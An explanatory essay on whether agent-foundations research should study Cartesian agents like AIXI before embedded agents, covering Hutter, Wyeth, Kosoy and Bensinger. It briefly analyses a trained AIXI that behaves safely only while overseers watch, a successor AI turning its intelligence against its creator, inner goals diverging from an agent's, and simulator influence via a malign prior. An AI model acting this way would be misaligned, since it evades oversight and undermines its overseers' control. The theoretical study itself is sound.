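# Whether to study Cartesian agents first on the way to a theory of embedded agents

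## What a Cartesian agent is, and what the dispute is about

A Cartesian agent is a model of a decision-maker that stands outside its world. It receives observations from the world and sends back actions, and the two interact in no other way. The name refers to René Descartes, who held that mind and body are different substances. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) takes the phrase "Cartesian dualist", as applied to artificial agents, from a 2012 paper by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring. Standard reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, relies on this model, as do most formal theories of rational choice. But people, animals and computers are all parts of the world they act on. An embedded agent is an agent modelled this way, as a physical part of the world it reasons about. Researchers who want a mathematical theory of embedded agents disagree about whether studying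 Cartesian agents is a sensible first step.

### One robot, described twice

Suppose a robot stands in a room with two buttons. One gives a reward of 1 at every press and the other gives 0, and the robot does not know which is which.

In the Cartesian description, the room is a function. In each cycle, the robot's program outputs a symbol, L or R, and the room takes that symbol together with all the earlier ones and returns a camera image and a reward. *Cartesian agent*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, gives the usual formal version, in which the agent and the environment are separate Turing machines (idealised computers). The environment sends sensory information to the agent, and the agent sends motor output back. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) specifies that the machines share two tapes, so that each reads what the other writes, and that each also has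 a private work tape the other cannot access. The private tapes are the most literal form of the Cartesian boundary. The button the robot presses can affect what happens in the room, but the way the robot chose it cannot, and nothing in the room can alter the robot's computation.

In an engineer's description of the same room, the robot's processor is a circuit board that draws current from the same supply as the buttons and warms the same air. A press of the left button is now an event inside the room, caused by earlier events on the circuit board, rather than an input from outside. If the physics is deterministic, a complete description of the room at noon settles which button the robot will press a minute later, so asking what would happen if it pressed the other button means asking about events that the room's state and physical laws rule out. The board is also far too small to store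 a complete description of a room that includes the board. A second board behind the wall may run the same program and press its own button whenever the first one does. The cable from one of the buttons might lead to the robot's own memory or power supply, in which case pressing that button changes the robot or puts an end to it. This is called the "anvil problem", after an agent that drops an anvil on its own head.

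### AIXI

The Cartesian agent that both sides usually argue about is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in March 2000. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, fits a slightly simplified version of it into one formula. It is easier to read when split over two lines, with $e_i$ for the observation $o_i$ and the reward $r_i$ of cycle *i* taken together, and with $a_{1:m}$ and $e_{1:m}$ for all the actions and all the $e_i$ from the first cycle to the last, *m*:

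$$W(e_{1:m}\mid a_{1:m})=\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_{1:m})\,=\,e_{1:m}}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

$$a_k=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{e_k}\max_{a_{k+1}}\sum_{e_{k+1}}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\Big(\sum_{i=k}^{m}r_i\Big)\,W(e_{1:m}\mid a_{1:m})$$

The first line gives a weight *W* to each possible course of events. *U* is a universal machine, one that can run any program, and *q* is a program that represents a possible environment. Given the actions $a_{1:m}$, *q* prints the percepts $e_{1:m}$, each consisting of an observation and a reward. The actions and percepts before the present cycle *k* form the history. Since the history is already fixed when AIXI chooses an action, the sum in the first line includes only programs that print the history's percepts when given its actions. AIXI learns entirely by permanently eliminating programs that get a percept wrong.

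Each surviving program $q$ has weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight. This weighting is the universal prior, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964 for predicting sequences. In his version, the prior probability of a string *x* is the total weight of all programs whose output begins with *x*. Short programs dominate this total. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) notes that it is roughly $2^{-K(x)}$, where *K(x)*, the Kolmogorov complexity of *x*, is the length of the shortest program that prints *x*.

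Solomonoff's programs print their sequence without extra input, whereas the programs in AIXI's sum also receive the actions as input. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) presents the two versions side by side. Much of the dispute depends on this difference. AIXI's hypothesis class, the set of environments to which it gives some weight, contains rules that assign probabilities to percepts given actions. None of these rules assigns a probability to an action, so AIXI has no beliefs about what causes its own actions.

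The second line of the formula specifies how AIXI plans. It alternates between maximising over actions and averaging over percepts because AIXI picks an action, sees a percept, and then picks the next action based on what it saw. A policy is the complete plan, which gives an action (or a probability for each action) for every possible history.

The two buttons show what the alternation contributes. Suppose the robot has two presses and considers only two programs, one of ten bits in which the left button gives a 1 and one of twelve bits in which the right button does. Their weights are in the ratio 4 to 1, or 4/5 and 1/5 after rescaling. If the robot starts with the left button, then with probability 4/5 it receives a 1, presses left again and ends with 2. With probability 1/5 it receives a 0, rules out the shorter program, presses right and ends with 1. The expected total is 4/5 × 2 + 1/5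 × 1 = 9/5. Starting with the right button gives 6/5 by the same calculation, so AIXI presses left. A robot that had to fix both presses beforehand could expect at most 8/5, by pressing left twice, so being able to react to the first result adds 1/5 to the expected total.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes AIXI as optimal in the sense that no other agent earns more reward on average over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior, though other agents can earn more in particular environments. This guarantee is only as good as the weights, which depend on the universal machine *U* because a program that is short in one language may be long in another. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) proved that AIXI can come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible score when it is scored with the weights of a different universal machine.

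No computer can run AIXI exactly. Hutter describes it as only limit-computable, which means that a program can produce better and better approximations to its choice, but no program can determine when the approximation has become correct. This is a problem for embedding because AIXI's hypothesis class contains only environments that a program can generate, and no program can generate AIXI's own behaviour. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) concludes that in a world with two AIXI agents, an environment containing one lies outside the other's hypothesis class. Learning theorists call such a problem nonrealizable, and the usual guarantees for Bayesian learners assume that the problem is realizable.

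Hutter considered agents with bodies. In 2003 he pointed out that a robot may work perfectly until its battery is nearly empty and then stop, which leaves it too little time to learn to recharge, so it needs some innate reflexes or protection early on. In 2012 he imagined Honda's humanoid robot ASIMO controlled by AIXI, with its camera and microphone supplying the observations and its battery level forming part of the reward. But in these examples the world can affect only the robot's body, and the computation that chooses the actions stays on its private tape. When Hutter writes that AIXI is "embedded" in an unknown environment, he means that it interacts with one, which is a much weaker sense of the word than the one described next.

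### Embedded agents and their four problem areas

The stronger sense became common through *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk. The survey compares Alexei, who plays a video game from outside through a screen and a controller, with Emmy, who lives inside the world she is trying to change. It calls agents like Alexei and AIXI dualistic. An embedded agent has no well-defined input and output channels, is smaller than its environment, can reason about and improve itself, and is made of parts similar to those of its environment. Demski and Garrabrant warn against treating these as four separate conditions. For instance, a world much larger than the agent may contain copies of it, which makes it unclear where the agent's output channel ends.

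"Embedded Agency" sorts the difficulties embedded agents face into four problem areas. Decision theory, as the paper uses the term, concerns what it means to choose the best action when the world is not a function from actions to outcomes. An agent that can work out which of two buttons it will press still needs a way to evaluate pressing the other.

The area called embedded world-models concerns how an agent can represent a world larger than its representation. A Bayesian learner starts with many possible worlds and discards those that observation refutes. When the true world is too large to represent, it isn't among the agent's hypotheses, so a number of theorems about Bayesian learning no longer apply.

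Robust delegation concerns an agent that builds, or becomes, something more intelligent than itself. The original agent has to make sure its successor will not use that intelligence against it, and the successor has to work out and respect the goals of a less intelligent and less consistent predecessor.

Subsystem alignment concerns conflict within a single agent. An agent that searches widely enough for solutions to a problem may find one that pursues a goal of its own, and that goal may differ from the agent's.

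Some problems in these areas may not come from the missing boundary. Demski and Garrabrant place "ontological crises", in which an agent discovers that its model, or even its goal, rests on concepts that do not match the real world, under embedded world-models. A commenter on the web version of *Embedded Agency* found this placement strange, since a Cartesian agent could face the same trouble. The objection seems right for any Cartesian agent whose goal concerns things outside it, though not for AIXI, whose goal concerns only the number on its reward channel. If a problem arises with or without the boundary, researchers can study it in whichever setting is easier, so the objection is relevant to where they should begin.

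### Three things that "Cartesian first" can mean

The phrase may be advice to begin with the Cartesian agent because it is simpler and understanding it will make the embedded agent easier to understand. It may also be a prediction that theorems, mathematical tools or standards of success worked out with the boundary in place will remain valid or usable once the boundary is gone. Or it may be a prediction that the final theory will extend the Cartesian one, with AIXI or something close to it as a special case.

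One can consistently accept the advice to study Cartesian agents first and reject the prediction about the final theory. The two-button calculation shows what a finished answer looks like: a single formula that fixes everything the agent does, and a definite sense in which no other agent does better. It also shows that this answer depends on a function that returns a percept for every press, including presses the robot never makes. The engineer's description of the room supplies no such function. A theorist can therefore learn from AIXI what to ask of a theory, but expect the final theory to start from something other than maximisation over a list of inputs, because AIXI's method is not available to an embedded agent.

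Results can also carry over into a theory that is not an extension of AIXI. When Solomonoff's method predicts a computable binary sequence, the number of its mistakes is at most a fixed multiple of the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity. That theorem does not involve actions, and it might be useful in a theory of embedded agents that shares little else with AIXI. An existing example of such carryover is Orseau and Ring's most extreme model, in which the agent is only a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the universe. Wyeth and Hutter describe this model as a drastic departure from AIXI that still uses the same mathematical tools, though they doubt that it is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little. But a theory that extended AIXI would have to keep some of what people have proved about AIXI, so if no results carried over, no extension would be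 possible.

Hutter and Cole Wyeth, of the University of Waterloo, are the most committed to the Cartesian model. Hutter calls AIXI a gold standard for practical programs to aim at, and he and Wyeth are looking for the most direct modification of it that would treat an agent's actions as part of the world to be explained. The work continues, and a July 2026 post by Wyeth announces AIXI Labs. Vanessa Kosoy also began with a Cartesian boundary, in infra-Bayesianism, a decision theory she developed with Alexander Appel. In this theory, beliefs are sets of probability distributions and the agent maximises its worst-case expected value. In 2021 she published a physicalist version, whose hypotheses describe the world with the agent inside it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Rob Bensinger and Nate Soares, who have all worked at MIRI, hold that the central Cartesian assumptions have to be replaced rather than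 patched.

Demski and Garrabrant are closer to this last group but more moderate. They write that they set up AIXI as "a bit of a foil", but also that it can serve as inspiration. They feel that they really understand how a dualistic agent works, and they want to understand the embedded one in the same way. So they use AIXI as a standard of understanding, without promising that a theory of embedded agents will keep its formula. The camps do not work in isolation. A researcher who co-wrote *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, a framework built on AIXI, has named Demski and Garrabrant among its inspirations.

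For years, most people in this debate considered it settled that AIXI fails once it is part of its world, though the arguments were largely informal. When Wyeth introduced *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* to other researchers in 2025, he wrote that he and Hutter had investigated the claim because he could not find a solid formal proof of it.

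## The case for starting with the Cartesian agent

The missing proof is a large part of Wyeth's case for working on AIXI. In his view, most criticisms of AIXI as a model of real agents are so informal that nobody can tell whether, or exactly why, they are correct. Few people have tried to find out. Most research programmes in agent foundations, the field that seeks a mathematical account of agents, have built their own concepts and tools instead of using AIXI's, though Kosoy's may be an exception. Wyeth dates some of the last major progress on AIXI to Jan Leike's doctoral research in the 2010s.

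### AIXI as a model to test

AIXI's critics usually concede that it is an excellent model of a very intelligent agent in a restricted setting, and Wyeth starts from this point. He argues that if the model breaks down outside that setting, a proof of the breakdown will show which assumption is responsible. He compares this with computational complexity theory, where researchers routinely turn obstacles into useful results.

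Leike and Hutter have already given one such proof, showing that AIXI can come close to the lowest possible score under another universal machine's weights. Some people saw this result as the end of AIXI research. In Wyeth's analysis, a badly chosen universal machine can give AIXI a strong initial belief that every course of action except one is disastrous. AIXI then judges exploration too risky, so it never receives the percepts that would correct the belief. Its predictions about the actions it takes still become accurate, and giving it a record of other actions and their results could correct the rest. The failure therefore comes from a prior that discourages exploration, and an agent with no Cartesian boundary could presumably fail in the same way.

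In his series of posts *AIXI Agent foundations*, Wyeth proposes the theory of AIXI as the central paradigm for the field. He wants to state AIXI's supposed limitations rigorously within that theory, and he expects that many of them can be repaired there or will never arise in practice. He has also written elsewhere that a very small modification of AIXI may be enough to overcome the problems of embeddedness, or at least to patch them. His main evidence is work in progress on versions of AIXI that predict their own actions, some of which use reflective oracles (hypothetical devices that answer questions about programs that may themselves consult the oracle). He adds that people got by as dualists for most of their history. The standard training of large language models also doesn't address embeddedness, yet many people expect such models to become generally intelligent.

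The points about people and language models suggest that a system can be capable without a correct theory of its place in the world. They are weaker evidence that the correct theory is a small modification of AIXI, since neither people nor language models compute anything like AIXI's formula.

Checking an objection against AIXI's formula can change how strong it looks. Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment, argued that a computer running something like AIXI would eventually learn enough physics to explain its own outputs. In the room with two buttons, the simplest explanation of the robot's presses would be that the circuit board produced them, and AIXI's choice would play no separate role. AIXI would conclude that its choices have no effect. It would then act erratically, because one action would be better than another only under far-fetched hypotheses. Wyeth answers that every program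 in AIXI's sum receives the actions as free input, so no program has to explain them.

That answer seems incomplete, because a program that uses the input needs extra bits to specify where in the room the input takes effect, whereas a program that simulates the whole room, including the circuit board, can ignore the input. But Wyeth also makes the stronger point that a hypothesis on which the presses make no difference adds the same amount to the expected reward of each press, so it cancels out when AIXI compares them. Suppose AIXI gives 99% of its weight to programs that ignore its input, and 1% to programs in which pressing left earns one more unit of reward than pressing right. The expected reward of pressing left is then 0.01 units higher, so AIXI presses left. Christiano's conclusion would follow only if the far-fetched hypotheses outweighed the ordinary ones within that last 1%.

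Wyeth answers some other objections by proposing additions to AIXI. Soares argued that a computable approximation of AIXI could not bargain with someone able to read its code, because it has no concept of anything having direct access to its computation. For example, it could not run a certain program internally as a visible commitment to a deal. Wyeth thinks such situations almost never occur. He compares them to a doctor agreeing to treat a patient only if a brain scan shows a particular pattern. The patient could do little more than direct attention to one kind of thought or another. Wyeth suggests giving an approximation of AIXI a similar ability, so that some of its actions select computations to run and some of its percepts are the results. This would enlarge the sets of actions and percepts but leave the rest of the formula unchanged.

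Wyeth has retreated from his boldest claims. He originally titled the essay containing these replies as a set of rebuttals to nearly all criticisms of AIXI, and later called that a drastic overstatement. He now thinks that many of the criticisms are roughly correct but not formal enough. He also grants that we can learn nothing from the original AIXI model about AI systems that improve themselves. He would like to know the minimal conditions under which we could learn about them from a modified version, partly because he wants to delay self-improving AI. If embeddedness is an obstacle to self-improvement, a proof of that might help developers build useful systems that can't improve themselves. These concessions don't defeat his case for formal work, since a criticism that is roughly right is a good candidate for a theorem, but they make it harder to share the hope that a very small repair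 will be enough.

### The defects Kosoy lists

Kosoy also begins with AIXI, but she expects to change much more of it. Her learning-theoretic agenda aims for a general theory of intelligent agents, using the mathematics of machine learning. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), she builds AIXI up from an informal description of an intelligent agent as one that forms sophisticated models of the world and uses them to make and carry out plans that lead to its goals. Bayesian probability formalises learning from observations, the universal prior formalises Occam's razor (the preference for simple explanations), and maximising expected utility formalises planning (utility measures how good an outcome is). AIXI combines the three. She then sorts AIXI's flaws and gaps into five problems, and her programme for the foundations is to solve them.

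Real agents have limited computing power, and AIXI is uncomputable. Capping the resources of the programs in AIXI's sum can make the agent computable, but it is typically still far too slow to run. Fast methods exist for some simpler hypothesis classes, such as environments with few possible states in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. But those classes cannot capture sophisticated models of the real world, and they usually do not favor simple hypotheses.

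**Guarantees for the actual environment.** AIXI does best on average over all computable environments, but an agent acts in only one. Learning theorists therefore look for guarantees that hold in every environment of some class. In reinforcement learning, the usual one is a regret bound, which limits how much reward a learner loses compared with the best policy for the true environment. AIXI has no regret bound over all computable environments because some of them contain traps, where a mistake can't be undone. Suppose the robot's first button press fixes its reward forever, at 1 for one button and 0 for the other, and the robot could be in either of two rooms that differ only in which button is which. No first press is right in both rooms, and nothing the robot learns afterwards can change its reward.

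Even an environment without traps can take too long to learn. In another of Kosoy's examples, an agent gets a reward only after entering a password made of binary digits, and a failed attempt sends it back to the start without revealing which digits were wrong. A twenty-digit password has 1,048,576 possibilities, so finding it takes about half a million attempts on average, even though it can be written in twenty bits. The learning time therefore cannot stay in reasonable proportion to the environment's complexity. Kosoy attributes the difficulties with traps and passwords to the usual definition of a guarantee, whereas nonrealizability may be a fault in the agent's design.

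**Value ontology.** AIXI's goal depends only on its percepts, but a person can care about malaria patients they will never meet. One could translate a goal about the world into a goal about percepts by taking the goal's expected value given what the agent has seen. But this averages over many possible worlds, so a guarantee about the translated goal may not hold for the original goal in the actual world. Two agents with different senses also have different percepts, so their translated goals could not agree, because they would be about different things.

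**Descriptive theory.** AIXI's formula specifies what an ideal agent does with a given goal and prior. A descriptive theory would determine whether a given person, animal or program is an agent, and what its goal is. This is difficult because any behaviour is optimal for the goal of behaving in exactly that way. Kosoy proposes a measure of agency that discounts a goal by the number of bits needed to describe it, so a goal that just copies out the behaviour does not count towards agency.

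### Cartesian privilege

The fifth problem, Cartesian privilege, is the one that comes directly from the boundary. AIXI measures the simplicity of a hypothesis by the length of a program that turns actions into percepts. Physicists apply Occam's razor to equations for particles or fields, which contain no terms for cameras or retinas. To become one of AIXI's hypotheses, a physical theory needs a bridge hypothesis, a belief about how the agent's experiences correspond to physical states of the world. For a robot, this would include the rules for converting particle positions into pixel values. Kosoy calls such rules "bridge rules" and expects them to be enormously complex compared with the equations.

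In *14*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, Filan (2022) asked Kosoy whether it is enough to treat an agent as approximately Cartesian. She answered with the example of someone throwing a towel over an AI's camera, so that every pixel goes black. The AI might consider the hypothesis that ordinary physics holds while any pixel is lit, but that a physical constant changes once they are all black. A scientist would dismiss this hypothesis at once, but to a Cartesian agent it is only slightly more complex than ordinary physics.

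The program for ordinary physics already computes the pixel values, because it has to print them. Suppose checking whether they are all zero takes twenty more bits. AIXI would then give the strange hypothesis about a millionth of the weight of the ordinary one. Writing the same hypothesis as a law of nature would first require defining this particular camera in terms of particles. If that took a thousand bits, the ratio would be smaller than one in $10^{300}$. In AIXI's hypothesis class, the definition adds no bits to the strange hypothesis, since every physical hypothesis already includes a bridge hypothesis for that camera.

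No observation can correct this before the towel falls. Both programs predict the same percepts until the pixels go black, so the ratio of their weights doesn't change. After someone removes the towel, the strange hypothesis fails and AIXI drops it, but many other events are simple in terms of pixels and complicated in terms of particles.

A hypothesis with a millionth of the weight will rarely change what an agent does, but Christiano's argument that the universal prior is "malign" is more serious. Some short programs simulate universes in which civilisations develop, and such a civilisation might simulate an agent to influence it. AIXI's hypotheses then include a program that prints the simulated agent's percepts. Wyeth first judged the argument weak and complained that nobody had proved anything, but has since written that he finds it plausible. Kosoy writes in *The Learning-Theoretic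 Agenda* that thinking about this attack led her to formulate the problem of Cartesian privilege. So at least one informal criticism of AIXI was useful before anyone made it rigorous.

Kosoy explains the link with two agents, Alice and Bob. Even if their priors have the same form, each prior measures simplicity in terms of its owner's percepts. If Alice is far more influential than Bob, simulators have more reason to reproduce her point of view than his, so she will give more credence to being in a simulation. The two can therefore observe much the same world and still disagree about what kind of world it is. Kosoy conjectures, informally, that physicalist agents with similar priors and mostly shared evidence would come to agree. Anyone who simulated what Alice sees of Bob would have to simulate Bob as well, and a physicalist Bob would take that into account.

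AIXI can use hypotheses that include events from before the agent existed. A program in its sum may simulate a universe from the beginning, with the origin of the agent's body as an intermediate step, and print percepts only at the end. Kosoy therefore overstated one of her complaints when she told Filan that a Cartesian agent cannot reason about evolution or cosmology because its framework does not define events from before it existed. But AIXI has no way to value a theory of the past for its own simplicity, because the past counts only as part of a program for producing percepts.

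### Why physicalism comes later in Kosoy's programme

Kosoy told Filan that the need for such complex hypotheses should make people suspect that "something has gone deeply wrong". She therefore agrees with Yudkowsky, Bensinger and Soares that researchers must eventually abandon the Cartesian boundary, but she disagrees with them about how much researchers can learn before doing so.

Part of the disagreement is about method. Kosoy's rule is to start with plausible assumptions and try to build a theory from them. Richness, connections to other knowledge, explanatory power and practical usefulness are each evidence that the theory is on the right track. If no such theory emerges, researchers have probably still learned something. She gives this rule in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* while defending expected utility, and asks critics of that assumption for a better alternative, or for a very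 concrete problem that nobody can solve without one. When discussing whether to model a person as a single agent, she adds that she always starts with the simplest model and moves on only when it is well understood and clearly inadequate.

This is a sensible way to choose between theories, but it is less reliable when one has had much more work than the other. The results Kosoy cites in favour of expected utility come from control theory, game theory and reinforcement learning, where the Cartesian model is standard. A physicalist theory that only a few people have worked on will look weak by comparison, even if its assumptions are better.

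Kosoy has described her order of work in scattered remarks. In December 2023 she told Will Petillo that in her agenda she starts with AIXI and classical reinforcement learning theory, looks for what they lack, and builds towards that. She also writes that it seems reasonable to begin in a Cartesian setting for superimitation, her proposal for an AI that works out a person's goals and pursues them more capably than the person could. In April 2026 she announced *Stringological Sequence Prediction I*, a paper on efficient prediction without any actions. She planned to continue with robust reinforcement learning, then metacognitive agents, and ultimately "formal computational realism", her new name for infra-Bayesian physicalism, but she gave no reason for that order.

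She came closest to giving one in the conversation with Filan, who asked whether physicalism would help with each of several topics. For self-improvement, she thought the first investigations could do without it. For games between programs that can read each other's code, she imagined that several interacting Cartesian agents would probably be enough. Physicalism becomes necessary when a question concerns the prior. Her examples were bridge hypotheses, what an agent should infer from its own existence, and bargains between agents in different universes. The test is whether the question can be posed in a toy environment that leaves out actual physics. If it can, a Cartesian model will do, at least for solving a basic version.

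The general rule that Cartesian agents come first is only an inference from these remarks and from how the work went, and the work did not follow it strictly. Kosoy and Appel published their physicalist theory in 2021, well before anyone had solved the other problems on Kosoy's list, and in 2023 she still thought most of the work lay ahead.

The way the physicalist theory was built gives a more technical reason to study Cartesian agents first. The theory builds on metacognitive agents, which have ordinary actions and observations plus an internal interface through which they can run programs and see the results. (Wyeth's proposed answer to Soares is much the same device.) Such an agent can form beliefs about what a program will output before running it. A physicalist agent needs such beliefs because it finds its place in a hypothetical world by working out where that world runs the agent's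 own source code. Researchers could work out how an agent should hold beliefs about computations while the boundary was still in place, and then use the answer to remove it.

### What each side expects to carry over

Wyeth and Hutter expect nearly all of the AIXI theory to carry over to a theory of embedded agents. The universal prior would remain, perhaps extended to predict actions too, and the planning formula would need at most a small change. Wyeth also wants to keep AIXI as a limit for understanding agents with bounded resources. He doubts that how an agent copes with limited computing power will matter much to the important properties of early superintelligent systems, and he is not ready to replace Solomonoff's method with newer theories of bounded reasoning. Proofs of AIXI's failures would also remain useful, because they show precisely what a theory of embedded agents has to fix.

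Kosoy expects to keep AIXI's ingredients more than its formula. She would keep Occam's razor but apply it to descriptions of the world rather than to programs for producing percepts, and the programme also needs a version of the razor that a computer can use efficiently. Agents would still have goals, though a physicalist agent's goal concerns which computations the world runs and what they output. In both settings, infra-Bayesianism's worst-case expected values replace ordinary ones. She wants regret bounds, or something like them, to remain the standard of success.

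In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy writes that it seems impossible to define an ideal agent in the physicalist framework, and that researchers may have to settle for a measure of how agent-like a system is. If she is right, the physicalist theory will have no counterpart to AIXI's optimality.

### Whether the defects can be treated one at a time

Both versions of the case assume that researchers can work on AIXI's defects separately. Wyeth answers objections one by one and leaves open whether a single agent could combine all his repairs. Kosoy's list makes the assumption easier to check, because readers can see where one problem depends on another.

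Computational limits usually lead to nonrealizability, because an agent that can consider only hypotheses it is able to simulate has to leave out the real world, which is larger than any of them. The efficient learning methods that Kosoy mentions also depend on the absence of traps. If traps are possible, a few deterministic hypotheses are enough to make even approximating the best plan NP-hard, which means that it probably has no efficient general solution. A researcher can make progress on computational limits by assuming that there are no traps, but the result may be unusable in a world that has them.

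Kosoy recognises the general problem. While explaining how she has grouped her research directions, she notes in passing that some have little connection at present, and that if they succeed, researchers will face "the task of merging them into a unified theory". The Cartesian-first approach depends on that merging, and this is a substantial condition, because two solutions can each be correct under their own assumptions and still not fit into one agent, and work on either alone might never reveal the conflict.

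The history of infra-Bayesianism is evidence that a tool developed for one problem can help with others. Kosoy now presents it as a response to nonrealizability, but she told Petillo that she arrived at it by thinking about logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the results of computations. Researchers had taken up that topic because of puzzles in which something predicts the agent's choice. Infra-Bayesian agents behave well in environments that contain such predictors, and infra-Bayesianism also became the basis of the physicalist theory. Kosoy writes that she does not see how to get either result from the other approaches to nonrealizability. The physicalist theory also offered an answer to the problem of value ontology, but at first it placed what Kosoy called a "bizarre constraint" on what an agent could value. She has since reported a seemingly satisfactory solution to this.

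Superimitation combines the descriptive problem with Cartesian privilege, but the two do not yet fit together. To infer a person's goals, the AI must first treat the person as an agent, and Kosoy asks whether that agent should be Cartesian or physicalist. In 2023 she saw three possibilities. The person and the AI could both be physicalist. The person could be Cartesian and the AI could reason from the person's privileged point of view instead of its own, an idea she said was at a very early stage. Or the person could be Cartesian and the AI physicalist. Someone would then have to translate goals about percepts into goals about computations, and under the original constraint the AI would have ignored any wish that certain computations not happen.

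## The case for giving up the Cartesian assumption at the start

Kosoy lists the Cartesian boundary as one of five problems with AIXI. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Rob Bensinger consider it more basic, because Solomonoff's method of prediction already depends on it. In *The Problem with AIXI*, Bensinger (2014) develops Yudkowsky's arguments as a dialogue with Xia, an invented defender of AIXI who proposes one repair after another. Bensinger describes three symptoms: AIXI does not expect to die, it has preferences only about its own percepts, and it does not try to improve itself. He traces all three to what AIXI's hypotheses are about, so he wants researchers to replace Solomonoff's method rather than repair it.

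### What AIXI's hypotheses leave out

Each of AIXI's hypotheses is a program that produces percepts. The program may simulate the room with the two buttons, down to the transistors on the robot's circuit board. But AIXI's formula, not any program in the sum, determines how the agent will choose its later actions. The second line of the formula has a maximisation for every future cycle, so AIXI always plans as if it will still remember everything and pick the best action.

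Suppose the room has a third button. It pays 2 the first time, but it sends a current through the circuit board that makes the robot press the worthless button from then on. The robot has ten presses and already knows that the left button pays 1. An engineer would advise pressing the left button all ten times, for a total of 10. AIXI may instead expect 2 from the third button and 1 from each of nine later presses on the left, for a total of 11, and it would end up with 2. Neither faster hardware nor more practice with the first two buttons would correct this plan.

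Bensinger concludes that such mistakes come from AIXI's starting assumptions rather than a lack of data. A new agent might drop an anvil on its head because it has never seen anything dangerous, but more data would fix that. AIXI's supporters say it goes wrong only when it lacks data, so a mistake built into its prior counts heavily against it.

A commenter on the post objected that AIXI can represent the damage in another way. Some of its programs ignore every action after a certain event and hand control of the robot to a subroutine. In one, the third button gives a reward of 2 and then nothing more, whatever AIXI outputs afterwards. That program does not describe AIXI's choices as having changed, but it predicts the rewards correctly, which is enough for the right decision. In reply to a similar objection, Bensinger granted that AIXI's hypothesis class includes programs that could serve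 as experts on its own body, but he doubted that they would get enough weight. He added that his criticism "is very wrong" if AIXI starts without a concept of death but eventually arrives at one.

### Sensors and punishments

Xia first proposes a scanner that reports the state of each of the robot's transistors as an extra percept, so that AIXI can learn how its hardware relates to its surroundings. Bensinger replies that AIXI would predict the scanner's reports accurately but still assume that it will base its future actions on undamaged memories. In the room with three buttons, the scanner would give the programs more numbers to predict but would not change the maximisations in the formula.

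Next, Xia proposes training. Hutter has suggested that a person watch AIXI and control its rewards, so a trainer could lower the reward slightly whenever the robot starts to lift the anvil. Xia argues that an agent as good at prediction as AIXI would need to encounter only eight deadly things to recognise a ninth.

Bensinger has three objections. AIXI would learn what its trainers consider dangerous, so it would not avoid a danger they could not recognise. Small, temporary punishments would not stop it from jumping off a cliff to find out whether a large reward lay at the bottom. And AIXI would notice that punishments come only when somebody's hand is near the button, so it would expect none when it was alone.

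A larger punishment would help only with the cliff. If the robot has a hundred presses left, worth up to 1 each, the punishment it expects for jumping must be around 100 to outweigh any reward it predicts at the bottom. Avoiding that punishment might then dominate everything AIXI does, even though its expectation is false, since nobody will be there to punish it after the fall. An infinite punishment would be worse, because AIXI would have to avoid any action with the slightest chance of incurring one.

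The objection about the trainers' knowledge seems the weakest, because it applies to any inexperienced agent. One commenter wrote that their own children would have been maimed or killed without precautions and constant monitoring. The objection about unsupervised behaviour is harder to answer, because the better AIXI understands its trainers, the less likely it is to avoid the cliff when they are away. Bensinger sees a similar limit on training AIXI to improve itself. AIXI could learn which changes to its hardware its trainers reward, but it would make them for the reward, without understanding that a change could improve its later decisions. He concludes that the best Cartesian agents might avoid destroying themselves but would not start rapidly increasing their own intelligence.

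### Programs that end

Xia's remaining repairs change AIXI's hypotheses. One deletes every program in which good rewards continue after signs of imminent death, but nobody could list all the camera images that count as such signs. Another puts AIXI in a simulated hell before it gets its body, so that it will fear returning. Bensinger expects AIXI either to test the belief that it could return and discard it, or to be too frightened to test it and become wrong about other things too.

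Xia then suggests adding a third symbol, 2, to the 0s and 1s that AIXI receives. The 2 would stand for death, and Xia would delete every program that prints anything else after it. Programs that halt would serve the same purpose. Bensinger agrees that these changes are easy to define. But he objects that a program with a special ending is longer than one that carries on as before, so an agent that has only ever seen its input continue will give the ending very little weight.

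To see how little, suppose an anvil hangs above the robot's circuit board, and the robot can release it by pulling a lever without missing a press. AIXI considers two programs that have predicted every percept so far. One goes on printing views of the room after the anvil lands. The other is the same except for twenty extra bits that make it stop at that point. With *h* for the history, their relative weight is

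$$\frac{w(\text{ends}\mid h)}{w(\text{continues}\mid h)}=\frac{w(\text{ends})}{w(\text{continues})}\times\frac{P(h\mid\text{ends})}{P(h\mid\text{continues})}=2^{-20}\times 1$$

The last factor is 1 because nobody has pulled the lever, so both programs give the same probability to everything the robot has seen. The ratio is therefore about one in a million, and it stays the same however many cycles pass without a pull. If the robot has a hundred presses left, each earning a reward of 1, the danger lowers the expected reward of pulling the lever by 100/1,048,577, or about 0.0001. If a third program, with a thousandth of the total weight, predicts that the falling anvil will shake loose one extra unit of reward, it raises the expected reward by 0.001. This is about ten times the reduction from the danger, so AIXI pulls the lever.

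AIXI's standard definition already includes programs that stop printing percepts, so the probabilities that AIXI gives to the possible next percepts can add up to less than 1. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the shortfall as AIXI's estimate of the probability that it is about to die. Bensinger therefore overstated the point when he wrote that AIXI implicitly knows that death cannot happen.

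Martin and colleagues prove that death has the same value to an agent as an eternal state with a reward of 0. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no outcome is worse than death, and an agent that knows its environment avoids any action that is certain to kill it. If all rewards are negative, the same agent takes a fatal action whenever one is available. This is surprising because adding a constant to every reward normally doesn't change an agent's behaviour. Whether AIXI avoids death therefore depends on the range of rewards its designers choose.

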